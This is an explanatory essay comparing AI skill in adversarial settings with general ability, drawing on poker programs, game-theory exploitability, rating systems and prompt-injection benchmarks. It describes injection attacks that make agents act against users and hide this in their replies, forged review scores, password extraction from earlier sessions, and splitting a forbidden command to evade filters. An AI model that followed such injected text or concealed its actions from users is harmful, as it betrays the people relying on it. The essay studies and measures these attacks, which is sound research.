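# Does AI's skill against adversaries lag its general ability? Evidence from games, hacking contests and red-teaming

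## What it means to be good against an opponent who adapts

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. A language-model agent combines such a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and can act over many steps. These agents now do work that only specialists could do a few years ago. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and that it helped engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

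People can still trick these agents. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked one into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The contestants used prompt injection, which means they planted text in an email, web page or code file that the agent would read while working. The text had to make the agent act against its user's wishes and, in nearly every scenario, leave no hint of this in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%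 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants had advantages over most real attackers because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to provoke. The organisers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

The theorem and the live fish are too different to compare directly. But evidence could settle whether, at a given date, AI compares less well with skilled humans in contests than in tasks without an opponent, and whether that gap is shrinking.

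The date matters because models change fast. Claude Opus 4.5 is much older than the model that succeeded on Fermat, so contrasting its defeat with that model's success compares two different systems. The human comparison matters because a proof and a poker score share no unit, but in both cases the system can be ranked against skilled people. Tests of resistance to trickery often lack this comparison. Dziemian and colleagues tested only models, and human assistants fall for fake invoices too. An attack success rate above zero shows that people can exploit the agents, but not that the agents are easier to exploit than a human clerk.

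Telling whether the gap is shrinking requires comparable contests from at least two dates. Developers' own tests provide partial evidence. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor on every reported prompt-injection evaluation, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### General and adversarial competence

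General competence is how well a system does tasks that involve no opponent, such as coding, mathematics and research questions. These tasks can be extremely hard, but they do not change in response to the system's attempts. Adversarial competence is how well a system reaches its goal when others try to stop, deceive or exploit it. It matters most against an adaptive opponent, which observes the system's behavior and changes tactics to exploit it.

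Dziemian and colleagues tested whether more capable models are harder to fool by comparing thirteen models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Models with higher scores fell for attacks somewhat less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31), and with so few models, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. The pattern was clearer among the three Claude models, which had attack success rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%, with the most capable model the hardest to fool. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its capability does. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link between capability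 and robustness, but it shows that a high score on science questions doesn't guarantee robustness.

Skill against adversaries includes both attack and defence, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Attack means beating a defender, for instance by breaking into a guarded network or winning chips from a weaker player. Defence means giving opponents nothing to exploit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks reused from human contestants now work less than 1% of the time on some recent models, while its strongest attackers, teams of cooperating AI agents, still get through. Language models are both the successful attackers and the victims in that result, so a single score for "adversarial skill" would hide the difference between their attacking and defending abilities.

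A defender also has to stop every attempt, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt against even the most robust model in the contest had the same 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to beat it.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory gives "not being exploited" an exact meaning, at least in simple settings. The simplest is the two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-person poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy specifies the probability of each available action in every situation a player might face.

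Poker adds hidden information, facts that affect the outcome but that only some players know. A player cannot act differently in two situations that look identical to them, so theorists group such situations into an "information set", and a strategy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each set. Even Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck and one private card per player, has 936 information sets, according to *StratFormer* (2026). An observant opponent can also infer hidden information from a player's bets. A player who bets heavily only on strong cards soon reveals them, so good players bet heavily on some weak hands too.

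A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average, against any opponent, as the value of the game, which is what that player would get on average if both sides played the equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this guarantee "perfect defence".

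Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. In the form that *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) uses, it is

exploitability(σ) = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here σ is the player's strategy, u is the player's average winnings, σ\* is equilibrium play by both sides, and BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to σ. The formula takes the player's average winnings under equilibrium play and subtracts the player's average winnings when using σ against the most damaging opponent possible.

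Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Now take a player who likes rock and plays it half the time, with paper and scissors at a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper beats the rocks (−0.5 for our player), loses to the scissors (+0.25) and ties the rest, so the rock-lover loses 0.25 points a round. The same arithmetic gives the other average results per round:

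| Opponent | Rock-lover's result | Equilibrium player's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, so the rock-lover's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. The flaw never appears against the random opponent, even over a million rounds, or in the average over all four opponents, where the loss to paper and the gain from scissors cancel out. It shows only against an opponent who looks for it. Counting throws for a hundred rounds is enough to find it, because the rock-lover throws about 50 rocks, where an even-handed player would throw about 33, give or take 5.

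Attack and defence come apart in this example too. The paper-player takes the most that anyone can take from the rock-lover, but is wide open: if the rock-lover catches on and switches to scissors, the paper-player loses a full point every round. *StratFormer* makes the general point that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if its user has misjudged the opponent. The equilibrium player runs no such risk, and wins nothing from the rock-lover. (Rock-paper-scissors is harsh in this respect. In richer games such as poker, opponents make outright mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy can profit from them without hunting for them.)

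The prompt-injection contest produced a similar result. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of the successful attacks against every model. Those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL had a success rate of 0% against Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used them as a static benchmark, a set of attacks that does not change in response to the system, would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was secure. But participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

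Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in a game the size of Leduc Hold'em, but nobody can compute the best response to an agent that reads email. Practical measures have to rely on what actual attackers find, which can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that none is left. *Student of Games* also describes the equilibrium guarantee as less meaningful outside two-player zero-sum games, and says it is unclear how well equilibrium strategies would do with more than two players. Commerce, for example, is not zero-sum, since a shopkeeper and a customer can both gain from a sale. A shop could avoid being cheated by refusing every customer, but it would go bankrupt, so a fair test of a trading agent has to count the good deals it makes as well as the bad ones it avoids.

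### Purpose-built game systems and language-model agents

AI's best-known victories over strong human players mostly belong to systems trained or designed for one game. Many of them learned by self-play, in which a system repeatedly plays current or past copies of itself and keeps what works. OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2, is typical. According to *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), it reached strong play through large-scale self-play, and it received structured data from the game's programming interface, so it did not have to interpret a screen. The human effort behind such a system does not carry over to the next game.

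AlphaZero is less general than its reputation suggests, although it mastered several board games with one method. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that people must design its input and output layers by hand. Self-play also requires someone to fix the rules before training begins, and Scientific American adds that AlphaZero would fail at a game it had not learned.

A language-model agent has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. With a scaffold (the software, instructions and tools that developers wrap around it), the same model can write code, answer mail and attempt a card game from a description of the rules. But it has not played millions of practice rounds against an opponent that punished each bad habit. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* reports that simply prompting a language model for its next move in a board or card game usually produces frequent illegal moves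 and shallow strategy.

A win by a purpose-built system does not show that a language-model agent could do the same, because the winning skill sits in parameters learned through practice at that one game, which the language model does not have. A human playing against a game program such as AlphaZero can also only make legal moves, while a person facing a language-model agent can write anything, including a forged message from its supervisor. The older victories do show that machines can become very hard to beat when the rules are fixed and practice games are easy to generate.

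Credit for a win is harder to assign when the two approaches are combined. In *Code World Models*, the language model turns the written rules and some sample play into a Python program that simulates the game, and a conventional search algorithm uses the simulation to choose the moves. The model, the search algorithm and the scaffold all contribute to a win.

An AI can also lose because it is slow or new to the game, rather than because an opponent has worked out its habits. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argue in a paper that language models do surprisingly badly at games they have not met before. NYU Tandon's summary of the argument, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, says that models that seem to play well often rely on elaborate scaffolding built for that game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the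 paper's verdict on a language model facing an unseen game: "almost certain failure". It also mentions progress by Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that uses a language model to play some 3D games outside its training. But this evidence is about unfamiliarity, and many video games have no opponent who adapts. Slowness is another possible cause of defeat. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* cites a finding that leading models' scores on fast 3D tasks drop sharply when the game keeps running while they reason.

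### Built in, or a product of training?

Ankit Maloo's essay *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* separates chess-like work, such as coding, from poker-like work, such as negotiation. If AI does lag in contests, the essay lends support to two rival explanations.

On the view that the lag against adversaries is built in, it arises because language models learn from text, which records the moves people made but omits most of the thinking about opponents that produced them. Larger models of the same kind would therefore keep lagging.

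On the training view, models lag against adversaries because developers have mostly graded them on single finished answers, with no opponent to exploit predictable answers. If so, models trained against opponents who probe and react would catch up.

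## Measuring competence against opponents who adapt

### Win rates and ratings

The simplest way to measure competence in a contest is to count wins against a fixed field of opponents, but the result depends on which opponents are in it. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against one another, with 20,000 hands for each pair. Grok 4 came third, winning 27 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets), but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its profit came from large margins against a few opponents, and it beat the weakest model, GPT-5 mini, in 90% of their matches. Grok 4 would probably have placed lower without GPT-5 mini in the field.

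A win rate also doesn't show how the wins came about. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) points out that poor decisions under uncertainty still win some hands.

Rating systems correct for the strength of the field. Each player gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, *The Token Games* (2026) gives the prediction as

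P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

where E_A and E_B are the two ratings. A lead of 50 points predicts a 57% win rate, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Small leads take many games to confirm: *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point difference from wins alone takes at least 356 games per pair.

The Elo formula assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each will always beat one opponent and lose to the other. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts even odds for games whose result is certain.

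Ratings can mislead even when there is no full cycle. Suppose C beats both A and B 60% of the time, while A beats B 80% of the time. C and A then both win 60% of their games on average, so after equal numbers of games they get the same rating, even though C usually beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a case like this, and adds that near-copies of one agent can distort the ratings. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating, even by accident, by entering several versions of an opponent it beats.

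*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as usually a mixture of ladder and cycle. One fix, multidimensional Elo, gives each player extra numbers to represent the cyclic part. The cyclic part matters a lot for adversarial competence, because an opponent who can choose a style will choose one that beats yours.

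*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a current leaderboard that ranks 39 language models on a single scale, based on 147,015 contests in ten games, from chess to bargaining. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of the next model, which corresponds to winning about 59% of the time against it. The paper states that its method assumes each model has one strength across all the games. Six other ways of combining the results gave nearly the same order, so the ranking does not depend much on the formula. But a stable average can be a poor guide to how well a model plays any particular game. In the *Game Arena* tournaments, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the ten models at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the poker comfortably and came fourth at chess.

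### Exploitability and its limits

Exploitability does not depend on which opponents a strategy faces, and in small games a computer can calculate it exactly. Kingston and colleagues used five such games, including Leduc Hold'em. Their reference strategies were so close to equilibrium that a perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff.

Slightly larger games are already hard to solve. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games with cards, so that no model can have memorised the solution. They solved 27 of the benchmark's 50 games, and most of the others were too large to solve on one machine.

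On the solved games, five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Breaking even does not make the five unexploitable. Someone who always plays rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player, but loses every round to anyone who notices. The models had a mild version of this flaw. Where equilibrium play requires mixing two or more actions, GPT-6 Astra changed its answer across ten identical prompts in only 9% of situations. In these games, a best-responding opponent could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 from the weakest models, though this calculation assumes equilibrium play everywhere else and so leaves out gains from other mistakes. A good score on the GTO Wizard poker benchmark does not show that a model is unexploitable either, because the benchmark scores models by their winnings against a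 near-equilibrium program.

In a large game, researchers can train an exploiter, an agent whose only goal is to beat one particular strategy. Whatever the exploiter wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, since the best response would win at least as much. If an exploiter facing the rock-lover of the earlier example learns to play paper 60% of the time and rock otherwise, it wins 0.15 points a round, while the true exploitability is 0.25. An exploiter that wins nothing is only weak evidence that a strategy is hard to exploit, because the exploiter may be a bad one. The Go program KataGo looked unbeatable until researchers trained opponents specifically against it.

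### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

For agents that read email or review code, testers fall back on the attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts. If a defence fails against 2% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. That chance passes 50% at 35 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success over many tries. Suppose the average success rate is 2% per attempt. If 2 in every 100 deployed agents have a flaw that always works and the rest have none, an attacker who picks one agent and tries 100 times has a 2% chance of succeeding. If instead every agent falls for the same 2 messages out of a list of 100, an attacker who works through the list will always succeed.

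Attackers also learn from failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 21 scenarios to measure how much this matters. Each scenario gives a defending model a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets or deciding whether to accept a conference paper. An attacking model controls one part of what the defender reads, for instance the paper's author rebuttal. The attacker wins if the defender's output breaks a specific rule, such as accepting a paper whose review scores are too low, and a program checks this. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the checker's feedback. The defender has no memory of previous rounds.

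Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether. The table shows how often the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
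| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have called all three models nearly perfect. The rates were still rising when the battles ended.

These figures show both kinds of dependence. The chance of success per round rose from 0.3% in the first round to about 1.7% in the second and third, once the attacker had replies to learn from. It then fell to about 0.5% in the last five rounds, presumably because the attacker had already beaten the easier targets. Six of the 21 scenarios never produced a success. A separate experiment on three scenarios isolated the effect of learning. Attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while those who couldn't see it won none with the same 15 tries.

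Results also depend on whether the defender remembers earlier attempts. In another experiment on three scenarios, giving the defender a memory of the exchange cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. The default set-up, without memory, is realistic for the many deployed agents that start each session afresh, but it puts the defender at a disadvantage compared with a human clerk, who would remember earlier attempts.

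Some of the rise across rounds comes from the design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The benchmark is therefore better at revealing adaptation than at estimating how common it is elsewhere. The defenders also had no tools, so a "success" is a forbidden output rather than a real transfer or break-in. The checker missed some disclosures. A broader count that included secrets quoted inside refusals gave 152 successes instead of 108, although some of these only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

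An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defender. Against the same three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. The scaffold matters at least as much. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran on a single small model, gpt-oss-20b, attack success rates ranged from 6% to 32% depending on which team's defence was attacked.

The ranking of two defences can reverse once attackers adapt. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the defence that did worse against a fixed set of attacks did better against adaptive ones, letting through 4.8% of them compared with 12.1% for the other defence. The other defence had learned literal patterns, and an attacker got past them by assembling a forbidden command in pieces. *Metis AI* (2026) describes this kind of problem as an adversarial version of Goodhart's law, the observation that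 a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

### The attacker's cost and the Hawk Effect

Another approach is to measure how much time or money an attacker must spend before the system first fails. This fits practical security, where a lock that takes a week to pick is still useful.

In the logs of *Adaptive Adversaries*, the 108 successes took 13,189 rounds, an estimated 110 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 104 hours of battle time. That is roughly 122 rounds, a million tokens and an hour per success, counting both sides' usage. Repeating a success takes less effort. Jain and colleagues replayed winning sequences of messages without adaptation, and the sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other models.

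*The Hawk Effect*, a deliberately argumentative paper, proposes that half of the definition of machine intelligence should be how much work an adaptive adversary must do to make a system fail. The name refers to the way game-playing agents with superhuman results can collapse against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, which the paper describes as a structural risk for any system of finite capacity under adaptive attack. It recommends measuring intelligence on at least two axes. The first is competence at standard tasks, adjusted for the domain. This axis draws on the work of Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Intelligence* (2007), written with Shane Legg, formally defines intelligence as performance across a very wide range of environments. The second is the adversary's work, which the paper proposes measuring with the Adversarial Work Criterion.

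Two axes are better than one here, because the competence axis exposes a system that resists attack only by refusing every request. But the work axis has several problems:

- Testers observe only the attackers they tried. The cheapest known attack is an upper limit on the real cost, and a cleverer attacker can lower it overnight.
- "Work" has no natural unit. Computing time, money, human hours and number of queries can rank two systems differently, and an attacker who can copy the system and practise in private has a much easier job than one who cannot.
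- Failures differ in seriousness. Losing a game of Go and leaking a password are both failures, but they don't belong on one scale.
- Finite capacity applies to people as well. The argument gives a reason to expect some weakness in every system, without saying whether AI systems are weaker than humans. No attacker can rehearse a million times against a frozen copy of a grandmaster.

Evidence also suggests that which model is more robust depends on the attack. In follow-up tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker extracted a previous user's password from Opus in 38 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 12. In the conference-paper scenario, where the attacker forged new reviewer scores, the attack never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 battles. Adding a paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions contradicting the original material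 stopped the forged-score attacks in a separate experiment, but did nothing to protect the password.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a related objection to measuring intelligence on a single linear scale. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. On that view, a system can fail spectacularly under attack and still have high general intelligence. That seems right, but anyone deploying the system still needs to know how easily an attacker can cause the failure.

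### Do strategic scores follow general ability?

Measuring adversarial competence separately is useful mainly if scores on general tests don't already predict it. *GENSTRAT* provides the most direct test of this. Shadarevian and colleagues ran over 40,000 matches between twelve models, then compared the results with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. Across the eleven models compared, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean identical order.

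Much of that agreement comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the six best players, the two published rankings have a correlation of about −0.4. The best player, GPT-6 Astra, ranked fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first there and sixth at the games. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and the top players' scores overlap.

The games seem to measure something that LMArena scores don't fully capture. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The original ranking predicted performance on them with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for LMArena scores. With LMArena scores held constant, the correlation for the original ranking was still 0.90, although with only ten models the plausible range is 0.34 to 1.00.

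However, the games only partly measure skill against an adaptive opponent. Each match was a single deal, and the models remembered nothing from earlier ones, so neither side could learn the other's habits. Strong models gained most in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal might unfold, which is largely a matter of planning, and their lead shrank where it depended on who the opponent was. In a side experiment, models faced programmed opponents in games with known solutions. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 (within sampling error of perfect) when the rulebook included the opponent's strategy, and 0.81 when the model had to guess it.

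*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker relationship. Across ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, tested on five classic games, the correlation between size and score was only 0.37. The smallest Granite model had the best average in a sealed-bid auction because it always bid what the item was worth to it, the correct strategy under that auction's rules. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was best at a game about competing firms but almost the worst at Chicken, where two players each choose whether to dare or swerve.

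Model size is only a rough measure of general ability, and some of these scores reflect behavioral tendencies more than skill. One Granite model dared in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while the smaller and larger Granite models never did. In Colonel Blotto, a zero-sum game of dividing troops between battlefields, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100, leaving little difference to explain. Mammadli and colleagues also found that reliable comparisons needed about 150 runs, so strategic benchmarks that use only a handful may be unreliable.

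*AI GameStore* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 across seven models between its game scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general tests. The abilities it scores include physical reasoning, memory and visual processing, none of which requires an opponent. The correlation is good evidence that skill at games goes with general ability, but we can infer little from it about how models perform in contests.

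As models improve in general, they usually improve in contests too. Newer flagship models fill most of the top places on the leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 5.5, which has 226 points to the earlier Opus 5's 248. The link looks looser for defence, because science scores only weakly predicted resistance in the prompt-injection contest.

### A common yardstick

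None of these correlations can show that adversarial competence lags, because a correlation only measures whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other. If every model were ten years behind humans at poker and level with them at coding, the models could still rank in the same order on both.

Raw scores can't be compared across contests because they share no unit, and Elo ratings also have no fixed zero. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to 0, then estimated ratings on an outside scale by playing the models against the chess program Stockfish at different levels. This links the models' ratings to those of other chess programs, but most of the contests described here have no similar reference.

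Skilled people can serve as that reference. If a model does better than 90% of professional programmers on a set of coding tasks and better than 40% of professional negotiators against adaptive opponents, the two results can be compared, provided the professionals faced the same conditions as the model. A test of defence would therefore also send the forged emails to human assistants and allow the same number of attempts. Evaluators also have to specify the opponent, because the percentile depends on it. A Go program can beat every human in ordinary play and still lose to an amateur who knows its blind spot.

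Percentiles stop being informative once AI passes everyone, and they don't show how soon a gap might close. A delay in months does. For a chosen level of human skill, it is

lag = (date AI reaches that level in the contest) − (date AI reaches it in a comparable task without an opponent)

If AI matched the median professional at drafting contracts in January 2026 and at negotiating them in January 2027, the lag would be twelve months. Researchers would still have to decide which tasks are comparable, and a reasonable critic could choose others. The lag also depends on how fast models improve. When progress is fast, twelve months can separate systems of very different ability.

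## Poker: from purpose-built programs to language models

Researchers have pitted programs against professional poker players for years, mostly at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to their whole stack. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. Each hand has two forced bets, a small blind from one player and a big blind, twice as large, from the other. Nearly all the results convert to big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), the unit used here.

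In 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, one of the best programs of its day, over 80,000 hands. In January 2017 Libratus, a program Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in the two-player game (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm, 2018).

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Libratus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The program plays against itself, at random to begin with. For every action in every information set it keeps a running total, the action's regret, which records how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual play did. After each practice hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and does four things at each:

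1. It works out v(a), the amount that each available action a would have earned on average. It can do this because it knows both players' strategies.
2. It averages those amounts using its current probabilities σ(a), which gives the value of its current play: v̄ = Σ σ(a) v(a).
3. It updates each action's regret: R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄.
4. It sets each action's new probability in proportion to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero: σ(a) ← max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0), where the sum runs over all available actions b. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability.

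The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights the amounts in step 1 as if the player had been trying to reach each situation. The weight depends on how likely the cards and the opponent were to produce that situation, so the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the update. The program starts by playing each move a third of the time, and its opponent throws rock. Rock would have scored 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, for an average of 0. The regrets are therefore 0, 1 and −1, and the program switches to always playing paper. If the opponent then throws scissors, the program loses a point. Rock would have scored 2 points more and scissors 1 point more, so the total regrets become 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors. In the third round the program plays rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. Its current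 strategy keeps swinging like this, but when two copies train against each other, the average of all the strategies they have used settles towards a third on each move.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies always approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that after many practice hands each player's average regret is at most ε, and player 1 has won an average of u per hand. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than u + ε per hand against player 2's average strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2 has won −u per hand, and no fixed strategy would have earned player 2 more than −u + ε against player 1's average strategy. Player 1's average strategy therefore wins at least u − ε against any opponent, and when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. CFR drives ε towards zero as practice continues.

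### Libratus against four professionals

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so no computer can visit them all. Libratus first solved a simplified game that treats similar bets, and similar hands in the later rounds, as identical. In the last round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm call the solution the blueprint.

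The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous best program, by 0.8 ± 1.5 bb/100. So Libratus also searched during play. From the third betting round on, it built and solved a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand, which included the exact amount the opponent had just bet. With search, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6.3 ± 2.8 bb/100.

Search is harder in poker than in chess because the right play in one situation depends on how the player would act in others. A simple search assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and an opponent who hasn't can exploit that assumption. Libratus's safer method adds an imaginary choice at the start of the search. For each hand they might hold, the opponent can either play on against the new strategy or take the payoff that the blueprint would have given them. The opponent would play on with any hand that the new strategy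 was weak against, so the search has to correct that weakness.

Brown and Sandholm tested simple search and safe search in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In one game, exploitability rose from 4.1 to 39.7 bb/100 with simple search and fell to 1.0 with safe search. Simple search isn't always harmful, though, and in a smaller game it did better than safe search. Libratus used simple search once per hand, when it first reached the third round, and safe search after that.

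The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. The four professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, shared a $200,000 prize pool, of which $120,000 depended on how well each did compared with the others. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of all four. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002.

During the match, the professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Each night, from the first-round bet sizes they had used most, the program picked about three that its blueprint covered poorly, then computed proper responses and added them by morning. It made almost no attempt to exploit the professionals' habits, because that would have made it exploitable too. The four specialists searched seriously for weaknesses, playing 30,000 hands each for money, and their search failed, though the program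 was changing every night.

### Pluribus and the six-player game

Pluribus played the more popular six-player version. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm note that CFR's guarantee does not cover games with more than two players. Even a player who found an equilibrium strategy might still lose on average, because the other five could be playing strategies from different equilibria. The researchers therefore aimed simply to beat strong humans consistently.

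Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. With six players, searching to the end of the hand takes too much computing, so Pluribus searched only part of the way ahead. From that point, the search let each remaining player choose one of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Without such a choice, a search in rock-paper-scissors would rate always playing rock as no worse than any other strategy, because rock breaks even against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium strategy instead of switching to paper.

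Pluribus also avoided giving away its cards through its bets. Before each decision, it calculated how likely it was to have reached that point with each possible hand, and chose a balanced set of actions across all of them. It then took the action for the hand it actually had.

Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments with professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They adjusted the results with AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the effect of luck by comparing what happened with what would have happened on average.

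| Table | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13, taking turns | 10,000 over 12 days | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 2, playing separately | 5,000 each | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Both results are unlikely to be luck (p = 0.028 and 0.014), but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. One of the two professionals who played alone, Chris Ferguson, lost 2.5 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.0, a loss that chance could easily explain.

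Pluribus never changed its strategy during the experiments. In the first one, everyone kept the same alias, so the professionals could track each opponent's habits from day to day. Pluribus's results held steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. However, the 13 professionals had limited time to look for one, averaging about 3,800 hands each, roughly an eighth of what each of Libratus's opponents played.

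### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker strategy, but they lack CFR's billions of practice decisions. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models play against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The researchers work for the program's maker, which sells poker training software. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands against the program, with AIVAT used to adjust the results for luck. The models received a text description of each hand and had no tools.

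In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) ran two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against the same opponent with a similarly plain prompt. The table shows both sets of results alongside some reference points.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
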